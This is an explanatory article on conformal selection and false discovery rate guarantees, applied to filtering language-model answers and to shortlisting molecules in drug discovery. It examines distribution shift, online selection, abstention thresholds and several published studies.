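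The calibration answers and the new answers must also be exchangeable, which can fail in everyday use, for example when a new group of users asks harder questions. Suppose 20% of the calibration answers are wrong but 40% of the new ones are, while right and wrong answers each score as before. With clipped p-values, large samples and a 10% limit, about 20% of the accepted answers are then wrong, because the share of wrong answers among the new ones is twice what the method assumes. With null-reference p-values the limit would still hold, but not if wrong answers also scored higher than before.

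Updating a language model changes its answers. Gui and colleagues' theorem assumes the model is fixed, so labels for the old model's answers do not carry over to the new model's. The user can keep the prompts and references but must generate, score and label new answers. This takes little work when a program does the labelling, but much more when people do.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, has the same effect. For example, an instruction to answer in full sentences could increase the word overlap between repeated answers without making any answer more accurate. That overlap was the best predictor of correctness in the trivia test.

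Users may also rephrase a question until the filter accepts an answer. Suppose 20% of questions get wrong answers however the user phrases them, and the filter passes half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. About 2.4% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If users try up to five times and each attempt is independent, the filter eventually passes 97% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then more than doubles, to 5.5%.

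Researchers have measured such failures mainly in related conformal methods. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) built prediction sets with a coverage target of 90% for eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only two settings: temperature, which controls how strongly a model's probabilities favour its top option, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

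The largest failures came on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the models ran at a low temperature and the lowest precision. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used the eleven other combinations of settings, and 50.8% with the worst combination for each model. The failures were smaller on other tasks, and on one of them coverage exceeded the target for some models. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted how serious a mismatch would be.

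These figures measure coverage, not the FDR, but the same change could affect selection whenever the score depends on the model's probabilities. A lower temperature raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A new wrong answer can then outscore wrong answers in the calibration set that were generated at a higher temperature, which makes its p-value too small.

When the questions change, the effect on the guarantee has ranged from slight to severe. In *COFT* (2026), which uses conformal methods to reduce bias in a model's reasoning, coverage for LLaMA-2-13B fell from 91% to 88% on prompts in a different style and to 87% on prompts about different topics, against a target of 90%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports worse results for methods that remove doubtful claims from answers based on retrieved documents. With Llama-3.2-3B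 scoring the claims, the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different distribution. Some scoring methods that had seemed robust with Qwen3-4B were not robust with Llama-3.2-3B.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) tests an abstention rule for models that reason step by step. When calibration used an easier dataset than the test, the error rate was several times the target for two models. It stayed close to the target for a third model, which was about equally accurate on both datasets. Recalibrating on 25 labelled prompts from the new dataset restored control of the error rate in every case, although the system then answered fewer questions.

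No one appears to have published measurements of conformal selection's FDR after a model update, after a new system prompt, or once users have adapted to the filter.

### Answers that arrive one at a time

BH needs a whole batch of p-values, but a chat service has to decide on each answer as it arrives. Running BH again after each arrival can reverse earlier decisions. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with q = 0.10. The first answer has a p-value of 0.10, so BH accepts it. When a second answer arrives with a p-value of 0.20, the BH limits become 0.05 and 0.10. Neither answer passes, so the service would have to withdraw the first one, which someone has already read.

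Liu and colleagues' method never withdraws an answer it has selected, but it may later select one it first passed over. Such a switch is called an "accept-to-reject change" because "accept" and "reject" refer to the null hypothesis that the answer is bad, so rejecting the hypothesis means selecting the answer.

The method gives the t-th answer a weight γ(t), fixed in advance, and the weights add up to at most one. (BH in effect gives each of m candidates a weight of 1/m.) At each step, the method finds the largest k for which at least k of the answers so far have p-values no higher than k × q × γ(t), where t is each answer's own position, and selects those answers. New answers can raise k but never lower it, so a selected answer stays selected.

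The drawback is that the weights must shrink, which makes acceptance harder later in the stream. In the main experiments, the first weight is 0.01 and the 200th is about 0.00135. With 400 calibration examples, an answer that outscores every calibration null has a p-value of at most 1/401, with the exact value set by a random tie-break. At q = 0.10, such an answer is certain to pass if it comes first in the stream and the list, including itself, has at least three members. If it comes 200th, the list must have at least 19.

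Liu and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most q at every time step if the calibration examples and the stream are exchangeable. This bound applies to the whole list of accepted answers at each step, including those accepted after they arrived. It therefore does not cover the FDR among only the answers released on arrival, which matters for a chat service whose users will not wait.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-13B-chat with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For each dataset, 400 questions trained the predictor, 400 formed the calibration set and 200 formed the stream. Averaged over 100 runs, the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA stayed below every target at all four time steps checked. Each test drew its questions at random from one dataset, so it could not show the effects of drift. They state that the guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, and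 that their method receives no feedback on whether its selections were correct.

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, use that missing information. They start from alpha-investing, an older approach that treats permitted error as a budget. Each test has a level, and it selects the candidate if the p-value is below that level. Each test uses up an amount of the budget equal to its level, and each selection adds to the budget. The sum of all the levels, divided by the number of selections, must stay below the error limit.

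Feedback lets the method recover part of the budget it has used. Suppose it has made ten selections under a 10% limit, so the levels may add up to 1.0, and it has used 0.9. If feedback then shows that candidates accounting for 0.5 of that were targets, the method can recover the 0.5, because selecting a target is never an error. The budget for future tests rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

In the conformal version, feedback also enlarges the calibration set. Each candidate that turns out to be a null joins the calibration nulls, and the next candidate is compared with all of them. The rank of each new null among its predecessors is independent of the earlier ranks, so the p-values of nulls are independent. They would not be independent if all candidates shared a fixed calibration set.

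The proven guarantee limits the marginal FDR, not the FDR. It applies to a cautious variant that gains budget only when feedback shows a selection was wrong. This odd rule keeps the selection of targets from influencing later thresholds. The variants that performed best in the experiments kept the error rate below the limit, but they have no finite-sample proof.

The theorem allows both the share of targets and the distribution of their scores to change over time, but the nulls must remain exchangeable. It would still hold through a run of harder questions, but not after a model update that made wrong answers look more convincing. The theorem also requires the outcome of every decision immediately, so somebody would have to check each answer, including those the system withheld, before the next question arrived. Lu and colleagues mention language models as an application, but their four real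 datasets concern job applicants, diabetes, income and aircraft noise.

### How much output a filter must withhold

Even with perfectly comparable data, a filter may have to withhold a large part of a model's output, and Kotte (2026) works out how much in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* Conformal risk control, as Kotte uses it, sets a threshold on a confidence score so that the average loss among released outputs is at most α, with a chosen probability over calibration sets. The loss is zero or one for a right-or-wrong answer, but it can also be partial, as when a model extracts only some of the names in a text.

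Let μ be the average loss before filtering and p the share of outputs released. The released outputs contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, since no loss exceeds one. Hence μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld is at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 24% of answers are wrong and the limit is 10%, any such method must withhold at least 15.6% of them. Out of 100 answers, 76 are right, and a list containing all 76 can include only about eight wrong ones before its error rate exceeds 10%. On NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, five of Kotte's models had an average error rate of 80%, so the same limit would require withholding at least 78% of their answers on average.

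An FDR limit is slightly more lenient, because some lists may exceed it if others fall below it. In the first example, a method could accept everything in some batches and only the correct answers in the rest. The floor is then μ − α, or 14%.

Only a score that ranks outputs perfectly can reach the floor. If the score carries no information, every threshold leaves the error rate at μ, and the only valid choice is to withhold everything. Kotte's impossibility result therefore rules out meeting a strict limit only for systems that answer nearly every question.

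Limited calibration data is a further obstacle. Kotte compares three ways of bounding the true loss, each of which may fail for at most 10% of calibration sets. The simplest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(log(20)/(2n)) to the observed loss, where n is the number of calibration outputs above the threshold. It needs 150 outputs with no errors to certify a 10% limit. The empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the losses vary, needs 71. The third method places a series of imaginary bets that the loss is below the limit and certifies the limit once the stake has grown tenfold. It needs at least 49.

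Kotte tried these bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. The bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations respectively, and none of those exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. Most failures to certify came from the models' own error rates, which were above the limit on nearly every task except extracting structured data. A more accurate model directly reduces the minimum share of output that must be withheld. In finding names in news text under a 10% limit, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had to withhold at least 35.6% of its output, and the largest, with 72 billion, at least 15.6%.

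When a threshold set on one dataset was used on another, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. The shifts were large, with an error rate of at least 40% on the new data in every case. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each output, also exceeded the limit in 14 cases. It is designed to control a different quantity, the number of released errors divided by the total number of inputs. If a system releases 20 of 100 outputs and 8 of those 20 are wrong, this quantity is 8%, but 40% of the released outputs are wrong.

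The evidence for the adaptive method is less secure. Under the rule Kotte prints, too many errors lower the threshold, which would release more outputs instead of fewer. But in a test with milder changes, the method reduced the share of configurations over the limit from 60% to 4%, so the code may differ from the printed rule.

Kotte also proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases, and the data may change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee staying within the error limit at all times. Errors may become common while the system is withholding its output, without the system detecting it. With outcomes for every output, a monitor that released only what it could certify stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. Lu and colleagues' conformal guarantee also depends on feedback about unselected candidates. Under either approach, a service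 has to check answers that it does not show to anyone.

### Abstention methods and the errors they limit

In two papers from the summer of 2026, a question-answering system abstains when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Unlike BH, a fixed threshold lets the system judge each question without waiting for others. The first paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026), sets the threshold with upper confidence bounds, as SGR and COIN do, so that the error rate among accepted answers is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed threshold, this error rate equals the marginal FDR.

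The theorem and the printed algorithm do not match. The theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted failure probability δ among them. The algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, which makes it more likely that some threshold will look safe by luck. With a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, a single threshold needs 29 accepted calibration answers without an error under the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound. With 100 thresholds and δ divided among them, each needs 73. Kotte avoids dividing δ by starting from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first one that fails.

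The second paper, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, followed in August and drops the high-probability guarantee to accept more answers. Its method limits the marginal FDR only as the calibration set becomes very large. It chooses the most permissive threshold such that the observed error rate, with a small safety margin, is within the limit at that threshold and at every stricter one.

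In the paper's test of LLaMA-3.1-8B on CoQA with a 15% limit, the new method accepted 42.6% of the answers and exceeded the limit in 14 of 100 random splits. A threshold based on the Clopper–Pearson bound accepted 35.4% and exceeded the limit in 3 splits. A threshold based on the uncorrected observed error rate accepted 55.8% but exceeded the limit in 67. Across both models and both datasets, the new method exceeded the limit in 7% to 14% of splits.

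The printed formula for the new method cannot have produced all of these results. Its safety margin is larger than the credit for one correct answer, and the strictest threshold usually accepts only one answer. At a 15% limit, the formula therefore rejects everything unless at least six answers tie for the top score. The experiments presumably used a different version, so the reported gain over confidence bounds needs confirmation.

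None of the three threshold methods limits the FDR itself, as the table shows.

| Method | Error it limits | Form of the guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | FDR | Average over calibration sets and batches | Exchangeable examples |
| Liu and colleagues | FDR | Average at each time step | Exchangeable examples and stream |
| Lu and colleagues, cautious variant | Marginal FDR | Ratio of averages at each time step | Exchangeable nulls, immediate feedback on every decision |
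| Kotte, fixed threshold | Average loss among released outputs | Probability of at least 1 − δ over calibration sets | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Dong and Shinnou, as in the theorem | Marginal FDR | Probability of at least 1 − δ over calibration sets | Independent draws from one distribution |
| *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* | Marginal FDR | Ratio of averages, in large samples only | Independent draws from one distribution |

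## How is it used to choose molecules in drug discovery?

Early in drug discovery, chemists search a large library for the few molecules that act on a particular protein. An assay measures a molecule's activity, but assaying the whole library would cost too much. The chemists therefore assay part of it and train a model on the results. This quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a molecule's activity from thousands of numbers that describe its structure. The chemists then assay only the most promising of the remaining molecules.

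Chemists can use conformal selection to shortlist molecules for assays. The false discovery rate (FDR) is then the expected share of assays wasted on molecules that fail the selection criterion. Some of the molecules that already have assay results are used to train the model, and the rest form the calibration set. The criterion is usually activity above a cutoff, but for counter-screening it is activity below one, because chemists want molecules that do not act on proteins linked to side effects.

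### Molecules active against HIV

Drug discovery researchers were using conformal prediction before conformal selection existed. According to Jin and Candès, these researchers attached intervals to predicted activities and then picked compounds by rules of thumb, such as choosing those with a high prediction and a fairly short interval. Such rules do not limit the share of wrong picks.

Jin and Candès measured the problem on a public dataset of 41,127 molecules tested for activity against HIV, of which about 3% are active. In each of 100 runs, they split the data at random. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the molecules, used 20% as the calibration set, and used the remaining 20%, about 8,200 molecules, as the test pool.

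The first approach was to select every molecule whose prediction set was {active}. At 90% coverage, roughly 80% of the selected molecules were false picks, and at 99% coverage more than 35% still were.

The table gives the results of conformal selection on the same data, as averages over the 100 runs.

| Limit q | p-value | FDR | Power | Molecules selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Clipped | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
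| 10% | Null-reference | 8.6% | 7.4% | 24.8 |
| 20% | Clipped | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 20% | Null-reference | 19.2% | 16.9% | 61.8 |
| 50% | Clipped | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |
| 50% | Null-reference | 47.4% | 39.7% | 222 |

At the 10% limit, the method selects about 26 of the 8,200 molecules, and roughly 24 of them are active. A laboratory that picked molecules at random would need about 800 assays to find as many. But the list contains only 8% of the active molecules in the pool, because a molecule needed a score of about 0.8 from the network to be selected and few active molecules scored that high. Jin and Candès trained the network for only three passes through the data, and they expect a stronger model could find more.

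Raising the limit q from 20% to 50% adds about 176 molecules to the list, of which roughly 70 are active. About 60% of the additional assays therefore test inactive molecules, which is more than the 50% limit. A laboratory deciding whether to raise q should look at the error rate among the added molecules, because the average over the whole list includes the better picks it already had.

A very strict limit may be unachievable when active molecules are rare because, as Jin and Candès point out, there may be no kind of molecule that is active with a probability as high as 1 − q. They suggest setting q moderately above the share of positive examples in the training data. For this dataset, the limit would be just above 3%, stricter than any they tried, so the suggestion is of little use for screening.

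### Pairs of drugs and proteins

A company may want to know which drugs bind strongly to any of several proteins. Jin and Candès tested this case on 30,060 drug–protein pairs with measured binding strengths. They trained the model on 20% of the pairs, calibrated on another 20% and selected from the remaining 60%, to imitate having screened only a small part of a library.

The cutoff for each drug-protein pair was the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile of the binding strengths in the training data for the same protein, because drugs generally bind more strongly to some proteins than to others. A pair could therefore be selected ahead of another with a higher predicted binding strength if the first pair's protein had a lower cutoff.

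The FDR stayed within limits of 10%, 20% and 50% at all three percentiles. Clipped p-values brought the FDR close to the limit, while scores based on the outcome minus the prediction left it much lower and found fewer strong binders. Power fell as the cutoffs rose. At the 10% limit, the share of errors varied noticeably from run to run.

Each cutoff comes from training data on the same protein, so the experiment covers only proteins that someone has already screened. Jin and Candès say that completely unseen proteins are a case of distribution shift and may need other techniques.

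### A comparison on 15 industrial datasets

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024), from McGill University and the drug company Merck, compared conformal selection with an existing screening method in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*. They used 15 datasets from a public prediction contest that Merck held in 2012. Each dataset has between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds, and together they cover activity on intended and unintended proteins and how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound.

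The existing method, eCounterscreen, from 2015, divides the distance between a compound's predicted activity and the cutoff by an estimate of the prediction error. It then uses past data to find a threshold for this ratio that keeps the share of wrong picks within the limit. This works with plenty of data, but with little data the threshold can be badly off. Bai and colleagues tested two variants. One estimates the prediction error by cross-validation, grouping compounds by their similarity to the training data, and the other trains a second model to predict the error.

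Bai and colleagues tested counter-screening, where the method looks for compounds with activity below the cutoff. In each of 100 repetitions, they randomly split the compounds, using 50% to train a random forest, 35% for calibration and 15% as the test pool. eCounterscreen needs data both to estimate errors and to set the threshold, so they divided its 35% into two parts. They tested limits from 10% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. They ran everything on the full datasets and again on random 10% subsets.

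The average share of errors under conformal selection was close to the limit and generally below it. Both variants of eCounterscreen often exceeded the limit on the 10% subsets, especially for small datasets and strict limits, and sometimes on the full datasets. The power of conformal selection was at least comparable to that of eCounterscreen overall and clearly higher on some datasets.

Conformal selection was also faster. On the largest dataset it took 39 seconds, while the variant with a second model took 71 seconds and the variant based on similarity took 22 hours. The advantage over the faster variant hardly matters compared with the time assays take.

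The original contest split each dataset by date and put the later compounds in a test set. Bai and colleagues used only the earlier part, because they needed the true activities to count errors, and they re-split it at random. The calibration and test compounds were therefore exchangeable, so the theorem already guaranteed the FDR result. The experiment is informative about power and about how eCounterscreen behaves with little data, but it does not show what the error rate would have been on compounds that chemists made later.

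In the smallest pools, the method can meet the error limit largely by selecting nothing. A tenth of the HIVPROT dataset provides about 112 compounds for calibration and a test pool of 48, where about three compounds meet the criterion. Without the random tie-break, any non-empty list at the 10% limit has at least five compounds, so if three in the pool meet the criterion, at least two of those selected would be errors.

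Power also depended on the QSAR model, and was typically low when the model predicted poorly. But in some cases, improving the model beyond a certain accuracy added very little power. Bai and colleagues conclude that a more complex model may not be worthwhile for this purpose.

### Several properties at once

A useful drug must bind to its protein, dissolve, reach the right tissue and cause little harm. An obvious approach is to run conformal selection once for each property and keep the compounds selected every time.

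Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Multivariate Conformal Selection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, and found that it can fail badly. They used 22,805 compounds with values for 15 properties, with 12,000 for training the model, 8,000 for calibration and 2,805 for testing. In the main task, a compound was acceptable only if it met all 15 cutoffs, which they chose so that 15% to 30% of the compounds were acceptable.

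With a limit of 30% for each property, the combined list of compounds selected for all 15 properties included 99% of the acceptable compounds, but 76% of the list was unacceptable. This can happen if few compounds fail any one cutoff but most fail at least one. Suppose the properties are independent and have equal pass rates, and 24% of compounds pass all 15 cutoffs. About 91% then pass each cutoff. Only 9% of the pool fails for any one property, which is within the 30% limit, so the method can accept every compound. If it does this for all 15 properties, the combined list is the whole pool, and 76% of it fails at least one cutoff.

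Dividing the limit by 15 leaves each list with a very strict limit. In the experiment, this approach found none of the acceptable compounds at an overall limit of 30%, and 0.3% of them at 50%. Even then, the combined list has no strict guarantee. For example, two lists of 100 compounds may each contain only five errors, but if they share just ten compounds, those ten may be the five errors from each list.

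The solution is to treat "passes all 15 cutoffs" as a single criterion. Computing the clipped p-value requires knowing only whether each calibration compound meets this criterion, so the usual guarantee applies. The remaining problem is to find a good score. Training a classifier to predict whether a compound passes all the cutoffs worked poorly here, and the method then selected almost nothing.

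Bai and colleagues instead predict all 15 values and measure how far the predicted values lie inside the acceptable region. When each property has its own cutoff, this distance is the smallest of the 15 predicted margins, so a compound's score depends on its weakest property. A second version trains a neural network to find a better score. It can handle acceptable regions with awkward shapes, but training uses most of the calibration data, leaving only about 800 compounds for computing the p-values.

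The table gives the power of both versions, averaged over 500 repetitions. The 15 values together had to be close to an ideal profile in the second task and far from a given profile in the third.

| Criterion | Limit q | Power, distance score | Power, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 15 cutoffs | 30% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Passes all 15 cutoffs | 50% | 43.3% | 19.3% |
| Close to an ideal profile | 30% | 27.8% | 8.6% |
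| Close to an ideal profile | 50% | 75.9% | 51.5% |
| Far from a given profile | 30% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Far from a given profile | 50% | 44.9% | 58.9% |

At the 50% limit, the FDR was between 48.8% and 50.1% in all six cases. At the stricter limit, the power on the main task was 1%, so the method found only four to eight of the 420 to 840 acceptable test compounds. A chemist with 15 requirements may have to drop some of them or accept that half the shortlisted compounds are unacceptable.

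The dataset is also imputed, meaning a procedure filled in values nobody had measured. The reported error rates therefore refer partly to estimated properties.

### Borderline compounds

A single cutoff forces a decision even on compounds very close to it. *Beyond Go/No-Go Decisions*, a preprint by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can damage the heart, and a common cutoff for this risk is 10 micromolar. Two similar compounds with predictions of 9.9 and 10.1 micromolar would get opposite decisions, although the difference is smaller than the errors of the model and the assay.

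Shi and colleagues use two cutoffs to divide compounds into clear fails, borderline cases and clear passes. A laboratory can drop the predicted fails, let the predicted passes skip the current assay, and send the borderline compounds to a cheaper test. They concede that the borderline group has little practical value if no cheaper test exists.

They apply conformal selection to this problem in two ways. The first selects borderline compounds, and its FDR is the expected share of the cheaper tests that go to compounds that are not borderline. The second selects the clear cases, and its FDR is the expected share of the selected compounds that are borderline.

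Neither version limits what may be the most expensive mistake, labeling a failing compound as a pass. Suppose the second version selects 100 compounds as clear cases, of which five are borderline and 20 are fails that the laboratory labels as passes. The FDP is 5%, because the 20 fails are clear cases and the criterion doesn't depend on which side of the interval they are on. In the first version, every compound that the method does not select counts as a pass or a fail by default, and no error limit covers those labels. A laboratory that worries about false passes could run ordinary conformal selection with "activity above the upper cutoff" as the criterion.

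The main experiments test the first version on the same 15 Merck datasets, again with random splits. Between 11% and 65% of the compounds were borderline, depending on the dataset. The share of errors followed the limit reasonably closely. An extension of the eCounterscreen approach did about as well on the full datasets but was less stable on 10% subsets. Shi and colleagues also made a separate selection for each of the two cutoffs and kept the compounds on both lists. The share of errors then exceeded the limit on several datasets, much as it did with the 15 separate lists for multiple properties.

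At high error-rate limits, both the error rate and the power stop rising. Shi and colleagues say this is because the method has already found every compound the score can separate. For the conformal version, a simpler explanation is that the list already contains the whole pool. In one dataset, 65% of the compounds are borderline, so a list of all compounds has an error rate of 35%, and any limit above 35% lets the method select everything.

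The preprint also shows how to take unequal costs into account. Shi and colleagues assign a cost of 10 to a follow-up test on a clear fail and a cost of 1 to a test on a clear pass. They then multiply a compound's predicted probability of being borderline by

exp(−η × (10 × probability of a fail + probability of a pass)),

where η sets the strength of the adjustment. With η = 0.2, a compound with a 50% chance of being a fail and no chance of being a pass keeps 37% of its score. With the two chances reversed, it keeps 90%. The adjustment changes only the score, so the FDR guarantee still holds. In the two datasets they examine most closely, the average cost fell, but a strong adjustment also reduced power.

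### Applying BH only to the highest-scoring molecules

Many screening projects first narrow the pool to the molecules with the best scores. Salimzhanov, Boranbayev and colleagues (2026) did so in *Calibrated Weighted Rank Aggregation for Virtual Screening*, where they searched for molecules that bind to the vitamin D receptor, a protein that helps regulate calcium. They used 503 known binders to train three generative models, which proposed thousands of new molecules. They scored each molecule with 11 existing methods and combined the scores, choosing weights that put known binders near the top of the ranking.

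In tests with 76 known binders held back, the top 1% of the ranking contained 16 of them on average, compared with 8 when all 11 methods had equal weight. The shortlist came from computing null-reference p-values for 11,872 new molecules, keeping the 1,000 with the highest scores and running BH on those at a level of 5%.

The 5% level no longer limits the FDR to 5% after such a cut. The BH limit at rank k is qk/m, where m is the size of the pool. The 1,000 molecules with the highest scores also have the 1,000 smallest p-values, so they keep their ranks from the full pool. But m falls from 11,872 to 1,000, which makes every limit 11.9 times as high. Running BH at 5% on the top 1,000 is therefore the same as running it at 59% on the full pool, provided the list from the full pool has at most 1,000 molecules.

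The FDR can get that high. Suppose 100 of the 11,872 molecules bind and have p-values close to zero, while the other p-values are spread evenly between zero and one. BH on the full pool selects about 105 molecules, of which 5 are false. BH on the top 1,000 selects about 243, of which 143 (59%) are false.

Keeping fewer molecules makes the problem worse. If only the top 500 are kept, BH at 5% would usually accept all of them even if the pool contained no binders, because the 500th smallest of 11,872 evenly spread p-values is about 4.2%, below the 5% limit for the last rank.

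Some filters preserve the guarantee. For example, a laboratory can exclude heavy molecules if it fixes the weight limit beforehand and also applies it to the calibration nulls. A laboratory that can test at most 1,000 molecules can keep the guarantee without a filter. It sets m to the size of the full pool and finds the largest k, up to 1,000, for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.

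The calibration set is a second problem in the vitamin D receptor screen, because the 59% figure depends on the calibration nulls being comparable with the non-binders in the pool. No laboratory had confirmed any non-binders, so Salimzhanov and colleagues took 2,699 presumed ones from the new molecules. They chose from the fifth with the lowest average over the 11 scores and left out any that closely resembled a known binder.

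The final score is a weighted average of the same 11 scores, so these calibration nulls have low scores. A non-binder from the middle of the pool can outscore nearly all of them and so get a very small p-value. With equal weights, every molecule from the upper four-fifths of the pool would have the smallest possible p-value, 1/2,700, whether it binds or not. BH would then accept all of them, even without the cut to 1,000. The actual weights are unequal, which reduces the effect, but the p-values are still probably too small.

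Salimzhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their non-binders are an approximation and describe the p-values as a way to set priorities. This use is reasonable because the ranking does not depend on the p-values. The 5% level should not be read as the expected share of failures in the laboratory.

### Shortlists with fewer near-duplicates

High-scoring molecules often resemble one another. In the vitamin D receptor screen, the top 100 new molecules had only 36 different scaffolds (the ring systems and links that form a molecule's core), and 34 of these already occurred among the known binders. A chemist may prefer a more varied list, because testing many similar molecules adds little information.

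Removing near-duplicates after the selection can push the FDR above its limit. Suppose 18 of the 20 selected molecules are active and share one scaffold, while the other two are inactive and each have their own scaffold, so 10% of the list is wrong. If the chemist keeps one molecule per scaffold, three remain and two thirds of the list is wrong. Correct picks tend to resemble one another when the model has learned one successful chemical family, so pruning may remove more correct picks than wrong ones.

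Diversity-aware conformal selection, a 2025 extension, avoids this by including variety in the selection step, so the FDR limit applies to the final list.

### Docking screens of billions of molecules

Conformal methods are also used in docking screens, but with a different guarantee. Docking software scores how well a molecule fits into a protein's binding site. Some libraries list billions of molecules, too many to dock one by one. Researchers can dock a sample, train a fast classifier to recognise molecules with top docking scores, and use conformal prediction to choose which of the remaining molecules to dock.

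Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage separately for top scorers and for all other molecules, but most of the molecules it labels as top scorers may still be false positives. Suppose 1% of a billion molecules would have top scores and the error level is 10% for each group. Up to 99 million of the other 990 million molecules may then have the prediction set {top scorer}, while there are only 10 million top scorers. More than 90% of the molecules with that set could be false positives.

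This may be acceptable for a first filter, because a false pick wastes only one docking calculation, while a top scorer that the filter drops is lost. Conformal selection is better suited to the later step, when each pick requires an assay.

The labels also differ, because a docking score is calculated and a top scorer may not bind at all. When Salimzhanov and colleagues ranked molecules by the docking program AutoDock Vina alone, the top 1% contained about 2 of the 76 known binders they had held back. That is about three times as many as expected by chance, but far fewer than the 16 found using the combined score.

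### Evidence from the laboratory

None of these five studies reports testing molecules in the laboratory after the method selected them. Four checked their selections against values already in the datasets. Salimzhanov and colleagues leave laboratory testing to future work. They say their top candidates are not ready for synthesis, because the generative models did not specify the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms, which strongly affects binding to this receptor.

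A prospective test would also have to account for how chemists choose which molecules to assay first. They often prefer certain structures, so the molecules with known activities may differ systematically from the untested ones. Random splits avoid this problem.

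## What happens when new molecules differ from those already tested?

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, point out that when chemists choose molecules to assay because they favour certain structures, those molecules become part of the data later used for calibration. The calibration data may therefore not represent the new molecules. Past data may also contain too many successes, and Choi describes a historical dataset enriched with successful compounds and a new pool in which most compounds fail.

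In industrial data, both the structures of the compounds and the share that meet the criterion change over time. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, divided the results of 15 AstraZeneca assays into five periods by date of measurement. Seven assays measured activity on a project's target protein, and eight measured general properties such as solubility. Both structures and shares changed more in the project assays. They suggest this may be because a project works through one series of similar molecules after another, while the general assays receive compounds from many projects. The share of compounds that met the criterion rose in two of the project assays and fell in two others.

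### A test on unfamiliar scaffolds

One way to imitate new chemistry is to split a dataset by scaffold, so that the test molecules have cores absent from the training data. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, used such a split to test conformal selection with clipped p-values. They changed only the calibration set, keeping the model and test molecules fixed.

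The dataset contained 4,200 molecules with measured lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for oil over water. A molecule was a target if its value was at or above the 80th percentile of the training data. Molecules with the most common scaffolds went into a pool for training and calibration. Every other molecule had a scaffold that occurs only once in the dataset, and 832 of these formed the test pool. The calibration set was either 441 molecules with familiar scaffolds or 428 with new ones. The table gives averages over 18 runs.

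| Limit q | Calibration scaffolds | FDR | Empty lists | Molecules selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Familiar | 29.8% | 28% | 16.1 |
| 10% | New | 13.9% | 67% | 0.7 |
| 20% | Familiar | 30.3% | 6% | 44.8 |
| 20% | New | 16.5% | 33% | 15.9 |
| 30% | Familiar | 35.8% | 0% | 91.8 |
| 30% | New | 30.2% | 17% | 72.2 |

With calibration on familiar scaffolds, the FDR exceeded the limit at all three levels, and at the strictest level it was three times the limit. The theorem applies to calibration on new scaffolds, so the 13.9% in the second row is due to chance. Twelve of the 18 lists in that case were empty, and the average depended on a handful of molecules. With so few runs, the difference between the two calibration sets was statistically clear only at the 20% limit.

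The model is more accurate on scaffolds it has trained on, so nulls with familiar scaffolds seldom get high scores. Nulls with new scaffolds get high scores more often, so their p-values are too small. Nulls made up about 80% of the familiar molecules and 78% of the test pool, so a change in their share cannot explain the result.

The damage depends on the property being predicted. In a second dataset, on whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, Srivastava and Kassetty found that the coverage of prediction sets stayed above its target with either calibration set. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports coverage of only 61.3% for the rarer class of the same dataset under scaffold splits. Coverage for that class was already only 64.8% under random splits, so new scaffolds accounted for little of the shortfall. Calibrating each class separately raised the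 rarer class's coverage to 94.1%.

A test pool made up entirely of molecules whose scaffolds occur only once may be harder than a real project, which usually reuses some of its earlier chemistry. Friesacher and colleagues warn that splits by structure, like random splits, tend to give inaccurate estimates of how a model will perform on future compounds, and they recommend splitting by date. No published study appears to have measured the FDR of conformal selection on a split by date.

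### Weighting the calibration set

Under covariate shift, the features x of a molecule are distributed differently in the tested and untested groups, but molecules with the same features are equally likely to be active in both. The calibration set can still be used in this case if each of its molecules is given a weight w(x), which is the frequency of its kind among the untested molecules divided by the frequency in the calibration set.

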